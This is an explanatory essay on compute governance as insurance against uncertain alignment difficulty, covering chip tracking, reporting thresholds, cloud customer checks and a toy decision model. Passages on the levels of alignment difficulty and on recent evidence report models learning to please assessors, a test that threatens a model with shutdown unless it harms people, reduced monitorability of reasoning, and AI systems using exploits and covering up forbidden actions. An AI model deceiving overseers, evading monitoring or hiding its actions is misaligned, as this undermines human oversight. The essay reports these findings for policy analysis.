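# Compute governance as insurance: is it valuable whether AI alignment is easy or hard?

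## The claim, and the ideas needed to understand it

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips in large data centres supply most of it. Governments already intervene in the market for these chips, for example by subsidising domestic production and restricting sales to rival countries.

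Some AI strategists want governments to go further and build the means to monitor and limit large-scale AI computing now, before anyone knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. They argue that if it is hard, governments could use these means to slow development while researchers look for a solution. If it is easy, the same means would still help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and stop a few companies or states from gaining too much power. Their argument resembles the case for insurance, but they also claim that the measures would be useful even if the disaster never came.

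Compute governance infrastructure is a mix of law, institutions and technology. It includes records of who owns advanced chips, requirements to report very large training runs, and identity checks on cloud companies' customers. A government can have this infrastructure without using it to restrict anyone. For example, knowing where the chips are does not by itself slow any project.

### How hard alignment might be

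Alignment is the task of making highly capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. Alignment difficulty is how much new science and care this takes. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested treating it as a spectrum, with markers such as building a working steam engine and solving the P versus NP problem. Sammy Martin turned the idea into a ten-level scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a large scale.

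- At levels 1 to 3, techniques that developers already use are enough. Models behave sensibly by default (level 1), or after training on people's ratings of their answers (level 2), or once other AI systems add ratings to cover unusual cases (level 3).
- At levels 4 to 7, good behaviour under testing no longer proves much, because a model may have learned to please its assessors. The remedies are still experimental. AI systems help people to supervise work that they could not check alone (levels 4 and 5), researchers inspect the model's internal workings for signs of deception (level 6), or they study dangerous systems in containment (level 7).
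- At levels 8 to 10, a system's abilities jump so suddenly that these methods fail. Researchers would need a theory in advance of how models generalise (level 8) or a replacement for deep learning, the basis of all current frontier systems (level 9). At level 10 alignment is impossible.

The numbers only rank the levels. Martin offers the ranking as a personal attempt and suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

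An easy world is a possible future in which current or modestly improved methods align advanced AI. In a hard world, those methods fail and researchers need much more time. Levels 1 to 3 are clearly easy, and levels 8 and 9 are clearly hard. Levels 4 to 7 are harder to classify, but a short delay may do the most good there because the techniques exist in outline and need work. At level 10, no delay of any length would produce an aligned system, so only a permanent restriction would be useful.

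Martin also points out that the uncertainty matters so much for policy because a strategy that is beneficial, even necessary, in an easy world can cause catastrophe in a hard one. Pressing ahead quickly is an example. A policy that did some good at every level of difficulty would therefore be very attractive, and supporters of compute governance infrastructure think it is such a policy.

### Why researchers still disagree about the level

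The optimists can cite recent results. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, described the company's main test. One AI system tries to draw a model into misconduct, for instance by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms people, and a second system judges the transcript. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this test between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one worrying class of behaviour.

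This sort of progress has made some researchers more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early-2026 survey of opinion in the field, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

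Leike does not go that far. His methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model has done, and he considers alignment unsolved for systems whose work people can't understand. His colleague Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), likewise called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but said he was still very worried about later ones. Much of the dispute is therefore about systems that nobody has built, so two people can agree on every test result to date and still disagree about whether the problem is at level 3 or level 8.

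Evidence from later in 2026 strengthens the pessimists' case. In December, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey also mentions that AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

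Some views fall in between. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) holds that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly for the higher stakes that new capabilities bring. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center put the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. That figure leaves out the risk that developers lose control by applying sound methods badly, which the director thinks could also happen. So even knowing how hard alignment is would not settle how much danger there is.

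### Compute, and why governments can control it

A developer needs three technical inputs to produce an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that data and algorithms are information, while compute relies on physical chips. People can copy and share data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but two developers cannot use the same chip at full capacity for different jobs at once.

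The standard unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, puts that at about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4. It also reports that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over the thirteen years to 2024.

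Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they generally take the most compute to train. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run the model on suitable hardware. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the original, so a government that monitors only the largest training runs will not see who uses the copies.

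Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs:

- It is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, usually in one place, and the data centre that houses them draws a large amount of power.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip to a particular buyer, and a cloud company can refuse to rent one out.
- It is quantifiable. Engineers can measure how many operations a chip performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so a regulator can write rules in numbers and check reports against them.
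- A concentrated supply chain produces it. Very few companies design advanced AI chips, fabricate them or make the lithography machines that print their circuits. At some steps there is only one.

The last property strengthens the first two, because a government that wants to find chips or withhold them can start with a few firms. All four properties describe hardware in bulk and apply much less to small amounts of compute. The number of operations is also only a rough guide to a model's danger. AlphaFold 2 reached superhuman performance at its task with a modest amount of compute, and a rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

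### Who makes the claim

The clearest early statement of the claim is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to halt dangerous AI projects worldwide. Barnett and Scher argue that if the world ever decides to stop AI development, it should have the means to do so jointly, and that this much "should be uncontroversial". Building the switch does not commit anyone to using it, and people can support it without agreeing about the risk. For those who doubt that misaligned AI is a serious threat, they add that the switch would also help against terrorism, the spread of dangerous capabilities and unauthorised use.

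Barnett and Scher consider alignment a hard problem, though they say it is unclear exactly how hard, and they want an eventual halt that might last decades. In their comparison of strategies, they rate the "Off Switch and Halt" scenario as low in risk from loss of control, misuse and war. Those ratings apply to a world that builds the infrastructure and then uses it, so they are weaker evidence about a world that builds it and leaves it idle, which is the case that matters to a sceptic.

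Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a related argument in 2026. He thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", which means gaining the option to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He sees the industry's reliance on compute as an important source of leverage. But his essay doesn't address readers who dismiss the risk of losing control over AI, so it isn't aimed at people who are confident that alignment is easy. He also warns those who favour restraint because of alignment not to assume that it helps with other risks in the same way.

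Sastry and eighteen colleagues, several of them at OpenAI when they wrote, argue that compute can help governments see what AI developers are doing, steer resources between projects, and enforce rules. Their argument does not depend on uncertainty about alignment. They do not prescribe particular policies, and they disagree about which would be desirable. They also warn of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the centralisation of power, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. In a shorter account, Heim and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword".

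### The argument in six premises

The insurance argument in its full form is stronger than anything these authors assert individually. It says that building the infrastructure now is worthwhile however hard alignment proves to be. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. Society will learn how hard alignment is too late to start building then.
2. In hard worlds, the infrastructure makes a useful slowdown possible, where a slowdown is any deliberate limit on the pace of frontier development, from a brief pause to a long halt.
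3. In easy worlds, it limits misuse and concentrations of power.
4. Its premium is small. The premium is everything that society pays for the infrastructure in worlds where it proves unnecessary.
5. It will still exist, and still work, when governments need it.
6. It does not create a danger of its own comparable to the dangers it guards against.

The first premise compares how much warning the world will get with how long it takes to build an Off Switch. *Returning to ARC* says that nobody knows when existing methods will break down and suggests that several could fail together, which supports the premise about warning. The construction time is less certain. Barnett and Scher say that building an Off Switch would probably take "months or more" once world leaders and companies chose to do it. A government could wait for clearer evidence if construction took months, but waiting could be fatal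 if it took many years.

Some people who take the danger seriously doubt the second premise. *Returning to ARC* says that an attempt to delay uncontrollable AI by four years would probably fail, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* calls a pause infeasible and questions whether governments would use the time wisely. Carlsmith is more hopeful about a delay of a few years.

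The third premise makes the argument independent of alignment difficulty. Martin argues that the risk of people misusing aligned AI does not depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse makes up a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easy. This shows that there would still be a risk to protect against, but not that control over large amounts of compute would protect against it. If it would not, the case for building compute governance depends on the probability that alignment is hard, which is what people disagree about.

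The remaining premises concern the infrastructure itself, and they are in tension with the others. A simple register of chips would cost little and threaten few people, but it could not alone enforce a long halt against a determined state. Stronger powers would make the second premise more plausible but the fourth and sixth less so. Barnett and Scher accept that an Off Switch could serve authoritarian ends, and rely on careful design and multilateral enforcement to reduce the risk. But making the infrastructure harder for a hostile government or an industry lobby to dismantle would also make it harder for anyone else to dismantle after an abuse.

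## Chip tracking, reporting thresholds and cloud customer checks

A government's options in a crisis would depend on what it learns from chip tracking, reporting thresholds and checks on cloud customers, and on what it still would not know. Chip tracking covers who owns the chips and where they are.

### Registries and inspections

The simplest form of chip tracking is a registry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that each entry might hold a chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the site or country where it runs. Recording new chips would be fairly easy because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. A government could require each chip to be recorded at the factory and its entry updated at every later sale.

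Chips already in use are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres, which concentrates on the largest, accounts for only 15% of the chips.

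Resale also makes chips harder to track. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells some directly and others through server builders and distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has records of what exporters have shipped but not of what each site holds now. Most chip owners don't have to keep inventory logs for the bureau, and a registry would soon be out of date unless they did.

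Inspectors can test whether a registry is accurate. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner hands over a plan of the racks, the delivery records and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then visit, choose chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the inventory and check that the equipment works.

Random sampling lets inspectors look for missing chips at a large site without checking every chip, though small losses are still easy to overlook. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, a random sample of *n* has a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of including at least one missing chip. When 5% are missing, a sample of 60 gives a 95% chance of discovering the problem. When 1% are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

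For a cheaper check, inspectors can direct a live video tour and give staff instructions they could not have prepared for, or the authority can pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. Sending chips away should not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already swap out faulty hardware. One US supercomputing centre with 1,056 advanced chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

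Owners can deceive inspectors, as a 2026 US indictment alleges chip smugglers did. A more basic limitation is that inspectors visit only the sites they know about. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied so heavily on routine facility inspections. To find undeclared data centres, an authority would need satellite images, informants or electricity records. High electricity use alone would not show that a site was training AI, because climate simulations and other heavy computing also draw a lot of power. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no published study measures how often detecting AI training from power use would raise false alarms.

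### How location verification works

Location verification is a way of checking a chip's whereabouts after sale without visiting it. GPS might seem the obvious tool, but satellite signals often fail to reach chips inside data centres, and faking them is cheap. Most proposals rely on timing messages instead:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware. The signature shows that the reply comes from that particular chip.
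3. The server measures how long the reply took to arrive.
4. Software converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the calculation uses half of the round-trip time:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

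A round trip of 10 milliseconds over ordinary fibre allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip could be much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs a moment to sign its reply. Even a chip in the next building could take 10 milliseconds to answer over a bad connection. The method can therefore rule out distant locations, such as one 1,500 km away, but it can't give the chip's exact position.

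The IAPS report illustrates this with measurements from a server in Osaka. A message takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between data centres in Osaka and Tokyo, so a chip in Tokyo must be within 933 km of the server. The actual distance is about 400 km. A 933 km radius around Osaka does not reach China, so a regulator could conclude that the chip isn't there. If the chip were in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 km, a range that includes all of Japan and much of China. The owner would then have failed to show that the chip was in Japan, and the regulator would have a reason to investigate, though no proof that the chip was in China.

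Long delays give very little information about where a chip is. According to the same report, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. So the servers have to be close to the chips. A server is useful for detecting smuggling if a legitimately located chip nearby can answer fast enough to show that it isn't in any restricted country. This is easy to arrange in South America and much harder in East Asia. IAPS estimates that several dozen servers worldwide would be enough for this purpose. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) puts the number needed for good accuracy everywhere at fewer than five hundred.

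A regulator who wanted more certainty could base the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, instead of its speed in fibre, because no signal can travel faster. The 10-millisecond circle would then grow from 1,000 to 1,500 km. But with larger circles, the regulator would clear fewer honest owners. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS thought the stricter rule might fail to clear chips in permitted places more than half the time.

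Several servers can locate a chip much more precisely than one, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test in which 169 measuring points on the internet placed a server with Nvidia's B200 chips within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 decoy sites. This is encouraging, but checking a claimed location is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere.

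Nvidia has begun to build something similar. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Nvidia presents the software as an optional service for data-centre operators. People disagree about whether the company could make such checks universal. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed US law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

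Timing a chip's reply doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom. The method works only when the chip is running and connected to a network, so it can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. A missing reply could mean that the chip has been smuggled or that a cable is broken. A skilled, well-funded owner may also be able to interfere with the measurements, which is why IAPS recommends the method as a deterrent and a source of leads for investigators. An authority with a suspicious result could send inspectors, question the seller or delay the buyer's next delivery, but it would need additional hardware features to disable the chip.

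### What a reporting threshold measures

Unlike chip tracking, which covers the hardware, a reporting threshold covers how the hardware is used. The developer estimates how many operations a training run will take and notifies the authority if the total exceeds a set number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and it imposes extra duties on the developer, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

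These numbers are easier to grasp as chips and days. Suppose a chip like Nvidia's H100, an older model that analysts still use as a yardstick, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip would complete about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 3,200 chips for 90 days, or 32,000 chips for nine days.

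The number of chips needed depends heavily on how efficiently they work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, which implies about half as many useful operations per chip as the earlier estimate. On either estimate, the developer needs a very large data centre.

The tenfold difference between the thresholds matters for detection. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. On the first estimate, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need a site of about 30 megawatts, and a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need one of about 3 megawatts. An authority might therefore notice an undeclared run at the higher threshold, but at the lower one it would depend much more on developers'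 honesty. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. Even the low end of that range would be enough for several runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

A threshold can also apply to a facility. Executive Order 14110 covered computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but under the rule the government would have learned about the capacity for a very large run before anyone started one. This early warning is valuable if the government wants to be able to slow development quickly.

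The amount of compute used to train a model is a reasonable first guide to its capability. Researchers in many fields of AI have found that performance on the training objective improves predictably with compute (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, 2024). But the objective may be, for example, to predict the next word of a text, and a model that does this well can't necessarily design a weapon or deceive a supervisor. Better data or algorithms can also make one model more capable than another trained with the same compute. Training compute is an especially poor guide to the capability of narrow systems such as AlphaFold 2. It also doesn't show how people will use the finished model.

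A fixed threshold that at first covers a few exceptional models can also soon cover many ordinary ones as the industry grows. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield found that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate it grows tenfold, the difference between the EU and US thresholds, in 20 months. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Regulators would have to review the threshold regularly to keep it matched to the same level of risk.

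A report gives an authority the developer's name, the approximate size of the run and perhaps its dates. The authority could then ask for safety tests or more information, if the law allows it. The report would not show whether the model was dangerous or whether the figures were true. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking the figures.

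### Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies

Cloud companies could provide such a check, because many developers rent their chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government should make these companies identify their largest AI customers, much as banks must identify theirs. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

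1. The government sets a compute threshold and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level used for the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.
2. The cloud company keeps a running total of the chip-hours that each customer uses, and receives warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the company checks its incorporation papers, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. It also asks what the compute is for.
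4. The company reports customers who fit a high-risk profile. Examples are a customer on a sanctions list, one with unexplained funding, or one that wants far more compute than today's best models need.
5. If a customer reaches the threshold and has not completed the checks, the company cuts off its access.

The running total is simple to calculate. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

FLOP = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

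Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 69 million chip-hours, and the warnings would come at about 35 million and 56 million. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, so they could apply the threshold without looking at anyone's code or data.

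This total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because it also includes compute used for experiments, failed attempts and serving users. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run itself, so some customers would cross the threshold without training a model of reportable size. They don't expect many borderline cases, though, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders this large also usually involve negotiations with a sales team, so the cloud company knows about them in advance.

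The scheme has gaps that one company cannot close through careful accounting. A cloud company cannot see what its customers rent elsewhere, and competitors that share this information may face antitrust problems. Shell companies can hide who is in charge. Customer checks also miss developers that own their data centres. This omission is serious because the most advanced AI research takes place at the biggest cloud companies or in partnership with them, according to Heim, Fist and colleagues, who want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use of its own chips.

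Experience with banks suggests that reporting rules need enforcement. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting increased sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but so did evasion by customers.

### Recognising a training run from the outside

Identity checks and chip-hours show who is using a lot of compute, but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Workload classification is an attempt to tell which from metadata, such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's files. Heim, Fist and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the outside internet.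 A cluster that serves users exchanges data with the internet all the time. The researchers interviewed six cloud companies and learned that providers often already collect such information to improve their services.

The most cited result comes from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Classifiers trained on these data were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten types of model. Heim and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy in commercial data centres. In most of this research, the people who built the classifiers ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups and with more uniform software and data than real customers use.

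Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, ten of them are reportable training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the real training runs and about 500 other jobs, so only about one in fifty of its alerts would be correct. Providers can reduce this problem by ignoring every customer who lacks enough chips for a frontier run. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking the remaining customers to declare what they are doing, testing those declarations with the classifier, and having people follow up on the doubtful cases.

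All of this assumes that customers are not trying to hide anything. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who deliberately disguise their work. A government would most want to find these customers, and their incentive to hide would be greatest during a slowdown, when large training runs might be illegal.

A cloud company also can't tell from metadata which data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test. To confirm either, it currently has to look at confidential code and data. Researchers are working on cryptographic methods that would let the company check without seeing them.

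### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Discussions of compute governance often conflate monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari defines monitoring as detecting what people are using compute for, verification as establishing that their claims of compliance are true, and enforcement as restricting or penalising those who break the rules. A government can do a lot of monitoring with little verification or enforcement.

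| Instrument | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes, of ownership and declared locations | No, unless someone checks the entries | No |
| Physical inspection | Only during visits | Yes, at known sites | No |
| Location verification | Yes, of running chips | Yes, of claims that a chip is outside a restricted area | No |
| Reporting threshold | Yes, if developers report honestly | No | No |
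| Cloud customer checks | Yes, of identity and chip-hours | Partly, of identity and reported compute | Yes, by cutting off access |

Penalties can back any of these instruments, but they depend on the law and on officials willing to enforce it. Avellar and Grunewald stress that their proposed inspections, location checks and customer checks are designed to detect violations. Someone must then investigate suspected violations and act on those that are confirmed.

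Cloud companies are the exception because they control the machines. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for these companies to close a customer's account, which they already do for other reasons. The companies cannot yet block one particular model while letting the customer's other work continue, unless they examine confidential code or data. A government that wanted to slow AI development could therefore forbid cloud companies to supply compute for training runs above a certain size, and the companies would be technically able to comply. A developer with its own data centre has no outside supplier to cut it off, so the government would need legal authority over the developer or physical control of the site to stop its training runs.

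## Insurance, option, hedge or robust policy

One can defend compute governance infrastructure as insurance, an option, a hedge or a robust policy. Each term implies something different about what happens if alignment turns out to be easy.

- Insurance costs something in every world and pays out in the bad one. A homeowner pays the premium whether or not the house burns down.
- A real option is the ability to take some action later, at some further cost, without any duty to take it.
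- A hedge gains in the worlds where one's other bets lose. An airline that buys oil futures profits from them when fuel becomes more expensive.
- A robust policy does tolerably well in every plausible world. A dominant policy does better than its alternative in every one of them.

The idea of a real option comes from finance. *Real Options Analysis*, a briefing from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), explains that a financial option lets an investor see how the market develops before deciding whether to buy. A real option applies the same reasoning to physical investments. For example, a builder who makes a car park's columns stronger than necessary can add floors later if demand grows. If it doesn't, the builder has lost only the extra cost of the stronger columns.

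This is close to what supporters of the infrastructure have in mind. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the capacity to restrict frontier AI in case they come to believe that its risks are unacceptable. He lists 15 ways governments could lose this option, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse and six as difficult. The five include better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. An option is normally valuable because its holder can wait for more evidence, but governments could lose this one while they wait.

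The infrastructure is a less certain hedge. Companies and governments are betting heavily that they can develop AI quickly and safely, and a means of slowing down would be most valuable if that bet failed. But to be a hedge, the infrastructure must still work in that case. If very rapid progress made alignment hard and also let developers train dangerous models with little compute, the infrastructure would fail along with the bet.

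Robustness matters when people can't agree on the odds. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) uses "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Alignment difficulty fits this description well. One response is robust decision making, which *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes as using computation to stress-test strategies against many plausible futures. The analyst looks for the conditions under which a strategy fails, without first settling on one forecast.

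### Why "valuable whether easy or hard" is a stronger claim

Fire insurance is worth buying because it protects the homeowner from an unlikely but ruinous loss, in exchange for a small loss in every year without a fire. The case for buying it doesn't require it to be valuable whether or not the house burns down.

The claim that compute governance infrastructure is valuable whether alignment is easy or hard is a dominance claim, meaning that building it is better than not building it in both cases. The claim is attractive because, if it is true, the case for building doesn't depend on how likely alignment is to be hard, so optimists and pessimists can support it without settling their disagreement.

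Showing that compute governance dominates doing nothing is also a limited result, because a government could spend the same money and political effort on alignment research or on defences against biological attack. Carlsmith similarly thinks people should compare campaigns to restrain AI with other uses of the same effort.

### Having the infrastructure and using it

A person can support building the infrastructure while opposing a slowdown. Barnett makes a similar distinction when he recommends that governments track chips, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring technology, follow AI capabilities and start diplomatic talks. He says that none of these measures amounts to a halt.

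A slowdown has large costs because it delays the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith considers an idealised case in which advanced AI would eliminate both ordinary deaths, at about 0.75% of people a year, and the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes, which he puts at 0.1% a year. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on the weight given to present people and future generations. He thinks a delay could easily achieve that for several years, though maybe not for decades. Someone who expects slower progress in safety research could accept his reasoning and still oppose a slowdown.

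Others worry that governments would be unable to lift an AI moratorium. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that officials would extend a temporary moratorium by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. A critic who believes this may also oppose compute governance infrastructure, since it makes a moratorium easier to start.

The line between having the infrastructure and using it is also less clear in practice than in theory. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. He would also require new chips to confirm their location before they could function. These rules would immediately affect a small laboratory that wanted its own chips, even if no government ever ordered a slowdown, whereas a register of chip owners would leave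 the laboratory free to buy them.

### A simple model

The model below is purely illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates.

net value = p·s·w·L + (1 − p)·B − c − a

- p is the chance of a hard world.
- s is the chance that the infrastructure survives and works when leaders need it.
- w is the chance that leaders then use it in time.
- L is the loss that a timely slowdown would avoid, after subtracting the cost of the slowdown.
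- B is the benefit of the infrastructure in an easy world, for instance from limiting misuse.
- c is the premium, which the model charges in every world.
- a is the expected harm from abuse of the infrastructure.

Suppose p is 0.2, s is 0.3, w is 0.2 and L is 100. The first term is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.2. If the infrastructure were certain to work and leaders were certain to use it (s = w = 1), the term would be 20. The low values of s and w therefore remove 94% of the term's value, even though the potential loss is far larger than everything else in the model.

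The value of the first term changes a great deal with s and w, as this table shows for p = 0.2 and L = 100:

| | w = 0.05 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| s = 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| s = 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

The largest figure is 80 times the smallest, but raising p from 0.2 to 0.8, a big difference of opinion about alignment, only multiplies the term by four. Two people may therefore disagree about the infrastructure mainly because they differ in how much they trust governments to act.

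Both s and w are probabilities conditional on alignment being hard, and they may be lower in that case than if alignment were easier. For example, at the upper levels of Martin's scale, AI systems gain abilities so suddenly that leaders might have little time to react.

Now let c be 0.6 and a be 0.4, which sum to 1. If B is zero, the net value is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the infrastructure is just worth building. It is insurance in the ordinary sense, with an expected gain of 5 in a hard world and a loss of 1 in an easy one. It would be dominant only if B were greater than 1, so that B alone outweighed the premium and the expected abuse.

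B could also be negative. Even if nobody abuses the system, rules that only large companies can afford to follow might strengthen those companies, and caution might delay useful products. If B is −1, the second term is −0.8 and the net value falls to −0.6. With these numbers the break-even point is B = −0.25, so a small harm in the more likely world would cancel the protection against a disaster 400 times as large. For a pessimist who sets p at 0.8, the first term would be 4.8, and the net value would be 3.6 even with B at −1.

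The model leaves out some benefits of building, such as protection against misuse in a hard world. It also includes abuse only as an average harm. An expected harm of 0.4 could mean a small, steady harm or a 1% chance that a government uses the infrastructure to cause a harm of 40. The formula gives both the same value, but a policy with the second risk might fail a robustness test, which depends on how bad the worst plausible outcome is.

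### Where the comparison with insurance fails

An insurer has a contractual duty to pay after a fire, and a homeowner can sue if it refuses. No insurer backs compute governance infrastructure, so society funds it and still keeps the risk. The infrastructure is more like a fire engine than an insurance policy, because it helps in a disaster only if leaders decide to act.

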